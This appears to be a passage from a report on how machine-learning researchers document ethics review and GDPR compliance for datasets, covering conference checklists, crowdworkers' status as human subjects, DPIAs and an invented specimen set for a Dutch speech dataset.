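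The answer does not describe the tables, which include loans made through the website LendingClub, consumer complaints about financial products, and reports of workplace accidents. By the team's count, 23% of the text columns hold names of people, organisations, places or products, and another 8% hold free text, a category that includes user reviews and medical notes. The table of whisky ratings probably identifies nobody, but the checklist does not show whether anyone looked for identifiable people in the complaints or the accident reports.

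Several of the researchers work at institutions in France and Germany, so the GDPR applies to any personal data in the tables, even if the source is public. The NeurIPS paper checklist has no question about the GDPR, so the team could answer every question correctly without telling readers anything about data protection.

Other teams have given the same reason more briefly, or given no reason. The justification in *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) is that the study analyses public data and has no human participants. In *Developing Large Language Models for Clinical Research Using One Million Clinical Trials* (2025), both the answer and the justification are "NA". The best of these short answers is in *TensorCommitments* (2026), which used de-identified American hospital records. It names the dataset and the access agreement its researchers signed,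 so readers can look up the conditions and judge whether the researchers were right to skip review.

Abdalla, Wahle and colleagues gave a much fuller statement in *The Elephant in the Room* (2023), a study of the technology industry's presence in language research. They picked one author at random from each paper at ACL 2022, a leading language-processing conference, for a total of 701 people. They searched for each person's CV and recorded their country, job title, employers, internships and company grants. Like the STRABLE team, they wrote that the study did not qualify for ethics review because the information was public and not sensitive. But they added that the GDPR required them to tell people about the data.

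The researchers emailed everyone in the dataset and offered to remove them or update their entries. At first 94 messages bounced, and 11 people still could not be reached after the team corrected the addresses. The team dropped those 11, removed nine people who asked to leave, and updated the entries of six who sent newer CVs, which left 681 people. The researchers kept the file on a secure server and promised to delete it six months after publication.

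The notice clearly worked, since 15 people acted on it, and removing 20 people reduced the sample by less than 3%. But Abdalla and colleagues name no legal basis. They also write as if the GDPR gave everyone a right to leave the study. The right to object is narrower, so the team probably offered more than the law required. Their statement covers only the CV file, although they also used software to extract authors' affiliations from 78,187 papers. An affiliation is personal data if it can be linked to a named author. The exception for disproportionate effort would probably have excused the team from emailing all those authors, but they do not mention the exception.

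### How often language researchers sought approval

To find out how common ethics approval was, Santy and colleagues searched the ACL Anthology, the main online archive of language-processing papers, for six terms such as "review board", "ethics committee" and "consent form". They found 210 papers up to 2019, read them, and concluded that 94% had sought approval. The search misses teams that had approval but did not mention it, though the researchers think this is rare. It may also overcount, because 29 of the 210 papers mention only a consent form.

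Almost no papers mentioned ethics approval before 2006. Mentions rose steadily from 2016, but appeared in fewer than 1.3% of the papers published from then on. At CHI, a conference on how people use computers, about 35% of papers mentioned approval, because most papers there include a user study. University researchers in language processing mentioned approval in 0.67% of their conference papers, and company researchers in 0.12%.

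A paper about grammar needs no ethics approval, so a low share of papers mentioning approval does not prove that anyone broke a rule. The figures are more worrying for tracks where research often involves people. At ACL 2020, only one of the 42 papers on new datasets and evaluation and three of the 24 on computational social science mentioned approval.

Santy and colleagues closely examined 58 papers, of which 24 had ethics-board approval for collecting data, 20 for having people label data and 12 for user studies, but only eight for scraping or reuse. They argue that reuse should ideally go to a board because the GDPR restricts the use of data for new purposes. This confuses ethics review with the GDPR, since a board's approval neither satisfies the GDPR's compatibility test nor provides a legal basis for processing.

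In 2020, NeurIPS began requiring authors to discuss the broader impact of their work. Afterwards, far more of its papers contained words such as "ethics" and "ethical", and slightly more mentioned a review board. A compulsory ethics section would contain those words anyway, so only the slight rise in mentions of review boards is evidence of any other change.

### What authors write in checklists

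The ACL, the association behind the main natural language processing conferences, introduced its own checklist in 2022. One of those conferences, EMNLP 2025, published the checklists of all accepted papers. Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, analysed 73,922 answers from 3,214 of them. Each checklist has 23 questions, which authors answer with yes, no or N/A. They must point to a section of the paper for a yes and give a reason for a no.

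One question is whether the authors checked their data for personal information and anonymised it. It had the fewest yes answers and the most N/As of the questions on datasets and other materials. Jinnath and Zhao suggest that most projects may use no private data, or that researchers may assume public data need no check. Their figures cannot separate these explanations, because a team with no data about people and a team that never checked can both write N/A.

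They also examined 2,074 cases in which authors answered no and had to explain why. About 45% of the explanations were empty or had at most ten words. Word count is a crude test, since "We release no data" is a complete explanation in four words. The proposed remedy, a minimum length, would probably make explanations longer without improving them. Empty answers are harder to defend, and one in six authors who said they had not discussed the risks of their work left the explanation blank.

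Contradictory answers are better evidence of carelessness. In 281 of the 1,809 main-track checklists (15.5%), authors answered no to a general question and yes to a detailed one that depended on it. For example, they might say that they had used or created no dataset and then that they had documented it. (The paper's abstract gives the share as 6%.) The mistake matters most in the questions about human participants, because a reviewer who reads that a study had no participants will probably not look at the answer on ethics approval.

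The related study *More Than 63% of IEEE VIS Research Liable to be Retracted?!* (2026) examined the 2024 and 2025 papers of IEEE VIS, a data visualisation conference. It recorded whether each paper with human participants reported ethics approval, an approval number and informed consent. An editor can use the approval number to verify the approval with the ethics board. Despite the alarming title, the study measures only what papers reported, and some researchers may have had approval without mentioning it.

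### Are crowdworkers human subjects?

The STRABLE team had no participants, but many other teams pay crowdworkers to do small online tasks such as labelling pictures or writing questions. Researchers disagree about whether these workers are human subjects or something closer to temporary staff. *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers* (Kaushik, Lipton and London, 2023) cites a count of 703 crowdsourcing papers at the leading natural-language-processing conferences from 2015 to 2020, of which only 14 mentioned ethics review or an exemption.

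Boaz Shmueli and colleagues, who made that count, suggest that all such work is human subjects research. American universities also differ. Loyola University's guidance covers any project that publishes data gathered by interacting with people, while Whittier College's may exclude interviews about things rather than people, such as asking students about the cafeteria menu.

Kaushik and colleagues take a middle position, based on the Common Rule's definition of a human subject as someone "about whom" a researcher obtains information. If workers mark the nouns and verbs in a text, the information comes from them but is about the text. If researchers pay one of two groups of workers a bonus for questions that fool a model, then compare the groups' questions, the information is about the workers, who are therefore human subjects.

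Their main argument is that a task should have the same status whoever does it. Researchers often label data themselves, and nobody thinks that makes them subjects of their own study, so workers who do the same job are not subjects either. Otherwise, every member of a research team would count as a subject, because colleagues constantly exchange information that ends up in research.

The objection is that crowdworkers can be harmed without being research subjects. One team asked workers to provoke a chatbot into abusive replies, which may be unpleasant to do all day. Kaushik and colleagues answer that employment and workplace rules should protect such workers, but platforms usually treat crowdworkers as self-employed, which puts them outside many of those rules.

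The distinction between data about workers and data from them also creates a loophole. Under the Common Rule, a researcher who interacts with people has human subjects only if that researcher also uses, studies or analyses the information about them. Kaushik and colleagues describe cases in which several teams hired workers to write questions and answers, trained models on the results, and released the datasets with a code in place of each worker's name. These teams had not studied the workers, so they may not have needed a review. Another team then downloaded the datasets and trained models to predict which worker had written a text. That team had studied the workers but never interacted with them and had no identifiable information, so it may not have needed a review either. A single team doing all of this would have needed a review.

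One team can produce the same result by splitting its project into two protocols. Kaushik and colleagues therefore propose that the Common Rule also cover researchers who release information about people they have interacted with, and that boards judge a series of related studies together. Judging a series would be difficult because machine-learning researchers often think of a question only after collecting the data. Extending the rule to releases would send many harmless datasets to boards, though most would qualify for an exemption.

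Kaushik and colleagues write that only an institutional review board can certify an exemption. The US Common Rule does not clearly require this, but HHS advises universities not to leave the decision to the researcher.

Under the GDPR, it matters much less whether information is about workers or only from them. A worker's account number, payments and answers are all personal data for the team that collects them. Under the SRB ruling, that team must tell workers who will receive their data, but a team that downloads the data may fall outside the GDPR. European law therefore also has a gap, though a smaller one.

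### Who reads each document, and what it proves

A careful European team may produce up to six documents about a dataset, and a company that trains a model on it may have to publish a seventh. The documents are written for different readers, and none is complete proof of compliance.

An ethics-board determination is a letter to the researchers, which the university, a funder or a journal may ask to see. It states that the project involves no human subjects, is exempt, or is approved. It proves that the board considered the plan it received, but not that the researchers followed that plan, as Duke University found.

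Reviewers can read the conference checklist, and at NeurIPS and EMNLP 2025 the public can too. The checklist proves only that the authors made a statement, but it is still somewhat useful because readers can compare the statement with the paper and hold the authors to it.

Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the datasheet in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), modelled on the sheets that come with electronic components. To help researchers decide whether to use a dataset, its creators answer questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, what people should use it for, how they distribute it and who maintains it. If the data concerns people, they also state whether they notified those people, obtained their consent, had an ethics review or assessed the effects on them. A datasheet is also evidence of what the creators knew. For example, CommonPool's curators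 warned in theirs of sensitive data that they released anyway.

Article 30 of the GDPR requires a record of processing, an internal register with an entry for each activity. The entry gives the controller's contact details, the purpose, the kinds of people and data, the recipients and any transfers outside the EU. Where possible, it also gives deletion dates and security measures. The data-protection authority can demand the register, but the public has no right to see it. The register shows that an organisation knew what data it held, but it need not give the legal basis, although many organisations add it. Organisations with fewer than 250 staff are exempt unless the processing is risky, more than occasional or involves special-category data. Few labs that maintain a dataset of people can therefore use the exemption.

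A legitimate-interests assessment records the three-step test that Meta had to pass. The GDPR does not mention this document, but a controller that relies on legitimate interests has to prove that it applied the test, and the assessment's date is part of the proof. The organisation's data protection officer reads the assessment, as does an authority or a court in a dispute. A public university that relies on its public-interest task does not need one.

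### The data protection impact assessment

The DPIA is the most demanding of these documents. Article 35 of the GDPR requires it before any processing that is likely to create a high risk for people, and gives three examples:

- extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects
- large-scale use of special-category data or criminal records
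- large-scale, systematic monitoring of a public area.

National authorities publish lists of further cases that require a DPIA, which the Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would replace with EU-wide lists. For other projects, the European authorities' 2017 guidelines give nine warning signs, and a project with two of them usually needs a DPIA. The signs include sensitive data, large scale, combining datasets, vulnerable people, new technology, and scoring or evaluating people. The narcolepsy lab's project has at least two, since it uses health data to estimate whether someone is ill.

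A DPIA must describe the processing and its purposes, assess whether it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people, and set out measures to reduce those risks. The controller must consult its data protection officer if it has one and, where appropriate, the people concerned or their representatives. If a high risk remains despite the measures, the controller must consult the authority before starting. The authority has eight weeks to give advice and can take six more for a complex case. The controller must review the DPIA when the risk changes.

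If the controller plans to run its model on new people, its data protection impact assessment (DPIA) must also cover the risks to them, which an American ethics board does not have to consider. A DPIA is less independent than board review, because the organisation that wants to go ahead writes it and in most cases no outsider sees it. The 2017 guidelines recommend publishing at least a summary, but the GDPR does not require it.

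### The AI Act's summary of training content

Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, to publish a summary of the content they trained on. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. Under the Commission's template, providers give the types and approximate amounts of data, name the largest public datasets and the web domains they scraped most, and state whether they used their customers' data. The summary is mainly meant to help copyright holders and others exercise their rights. A website's owner can learn from it that a company probably copied the site, but people can seldom learn from it whether the company has their data, and the provider need not state its legal basis under the GDPR.

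### A specimen set for an invented speech dataset

Suppose a private research institute in the Netherlands pays 600 people aged 70 or over to describe pictures aloud for half an hour each, so that it can train a speech recogniser, a program that turns speech into text. It relies on legitimate interests as its legal basis for processing the data. It would probably need a DPIA, because older people can count as vulnerable and the technology is fairly new. The institute names the dataset Older Voices and writes the following entries, much shortened here.

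| Document | Entry |
|---|---|
| Ethics-board determination | Protocol 26-014, speech recognition for older people, approved 12 January 2026. Minimal risk. Speakers sign a form and receive €20. Only researchers who sign an agreement may have the recordings. |
| Conference checklist | Ethics approval: yes, protocol 26-014. Payment: yes, €20 for an hour's visit. Check for personal information: yes, staff cut out names and remarks about health. |
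| Datasheet | Made to train speech recognisers for older people. 600 Dutch speakers aged 70 or over, 300 hours. Most live in the north, so a model may make more errors on southern accents. Staff cut out names and remarks about health. Available to researchers who sign an agreement. |
| Record of processing | Purpose: speech-recognition research. People: adults aged 70 or over. Data: voice, age, sex, province, contact details. Recipients: researchers under agreement, a German storage company. No transfers outside the EU. Deletion after ten years. Encrypted storage. |
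| Legitimate-interests assessment | Interest: speech recognition that works for older people. Necessity: existing recordings are mostly of younger speakers, and a model trained on artificial voices did worse. Balance: speakers knew the purpose, and anyone may object without giving a reason. |
| DPIA | Purpose: training speech recognisers for older people. Risk: someone clones a speaker's voice and phones the family for money. Likelihood low, severity high. Measures: signed agreements, no names with the recordings. |
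| AI Act summary | None, because a speech recogniser is not a general-purpose model. A company that later trained such a model on the recordings might write "speech datasets from research institutes". |

The institute repeats some facts in several documents and gives others only once.

| Fact | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Determination, datasheet, record, legitimate-interests assessment, DPIA |
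| Access only under an agreement | Determination, datasheet, record, DPIA |
| Approval number and payment | Determination, checklist |
| Removal of remarks about health | Checklist, datasheet |
| Errors on southern accents | Datasheet only |
| Deletion after ten years | Record only |
| Why artificial voices were not enough | Legitimate-interests assessment only |
| Voice cloning | DPIA only |

Facts that appear in more than one document have to match. If the ethics board approved access under an agreement but the datasheet offers a free download, anyone who reads both can see the conflict. At Duke, that comparison would have revealed the open release years earlier.

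Before other researchers copy the recordings to a shared server, they most need to know about voice cloning, but it is mentioned only in a document that the institute does not have to publish. The institute should also mention it in the datasheet. It could save work by writing the DPIA first and reusing the shared facts in the other documents, since the law requires the DPIA before the first recording, while the checklist is due only when the paper is finished.

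### Does documentation change what researchers do?

The longest record of what authors report about data labelling is *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used an AI model to extract details of 2,667 labelling tasks from 1,603 language-processing papers published between 2018 and 2025, and scored each task by the share of relevant details reported. The average score rose steadily until 2021, took a small step up in 2022, when the ACL introduced its checklist, and then rose more slowly than before. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no evidence that the checklist brought a substantial immediate improvement. Authors described how they recruited labellers in 90% of tasks, but reported any training in only 19% and language skills in 24%.

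That result is weaker evidence against checklists than it looks. The study had no comparison group, and NeurIPS had introduced a similar checklist a year earlier, so some language researchers may already have changed their habits. The study also measured only reporting, and a team may train its workers well without mentioning it, or fully describe poor work.

Xinyu Yang, Weixin Liang and James Zou (2024) analysed 7,433 dataset cards, the short datasheets on Hugging Face. Creators had filled in every recommended section for 86% of the 100 most downloaded datasets, but for only 7.9% of those that nobody had downloaded. The section on what to consider before using the data, such as bias and social impact, had the least text, about 2% of the total. A complete card can also be wrong, as the errors in the German Credit data's description showed.

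A good datasheet seems to help readers notice ethical problems in a dataset. Karen Boyd (2021) asked 23 machine-learning engineers to think aloud while working with a deliberately problematic dataset, and gave 11 of them a datasheet. Those 11 raised ethical problems earlier and more often than the others. The experiment was small, and noticing a problem during an experiment is easier than dropping a dataset that a manager has chosen.

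Timing probably explains much of the difference between documents. Soh (2021), in *Building Legal Datasets*, objects that checklists encourage researchers to justify choices they have already made. He instead proposes legal questions for each stage, starting before collection with which countries' laws apply. His framework overstates the role of consent in the GDPR by treating it as the normal requirement, but he is right about timing. A team that first considers at submission whether it should have notified 10,000 people has a strong reason not to examine the question closely. Researchers also have an incentive to answer yes. Jinnath and Zhao cite an earlier study of 10,405 submissions in which papers with more yes answers were accepted more often.

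Conferences could make N/A harder to use. NeurIPS, for example, could replace it with two answers, one for data that contain no information about people and one for data that contain such information from public sources. The STRABLE team would then have had to check its complaints and accident reports for information about people before choosing.
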